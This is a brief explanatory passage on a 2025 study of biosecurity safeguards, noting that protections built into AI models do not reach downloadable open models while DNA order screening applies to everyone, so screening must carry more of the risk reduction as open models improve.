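Of the safeguards in the 2025 study, protections on AI models don't cover capable models that people can already download, but screening applies to anyone who orders DNA, regardless of which model they used. As open models improve, more of the reduction the experts hoped for would have to come from screening.
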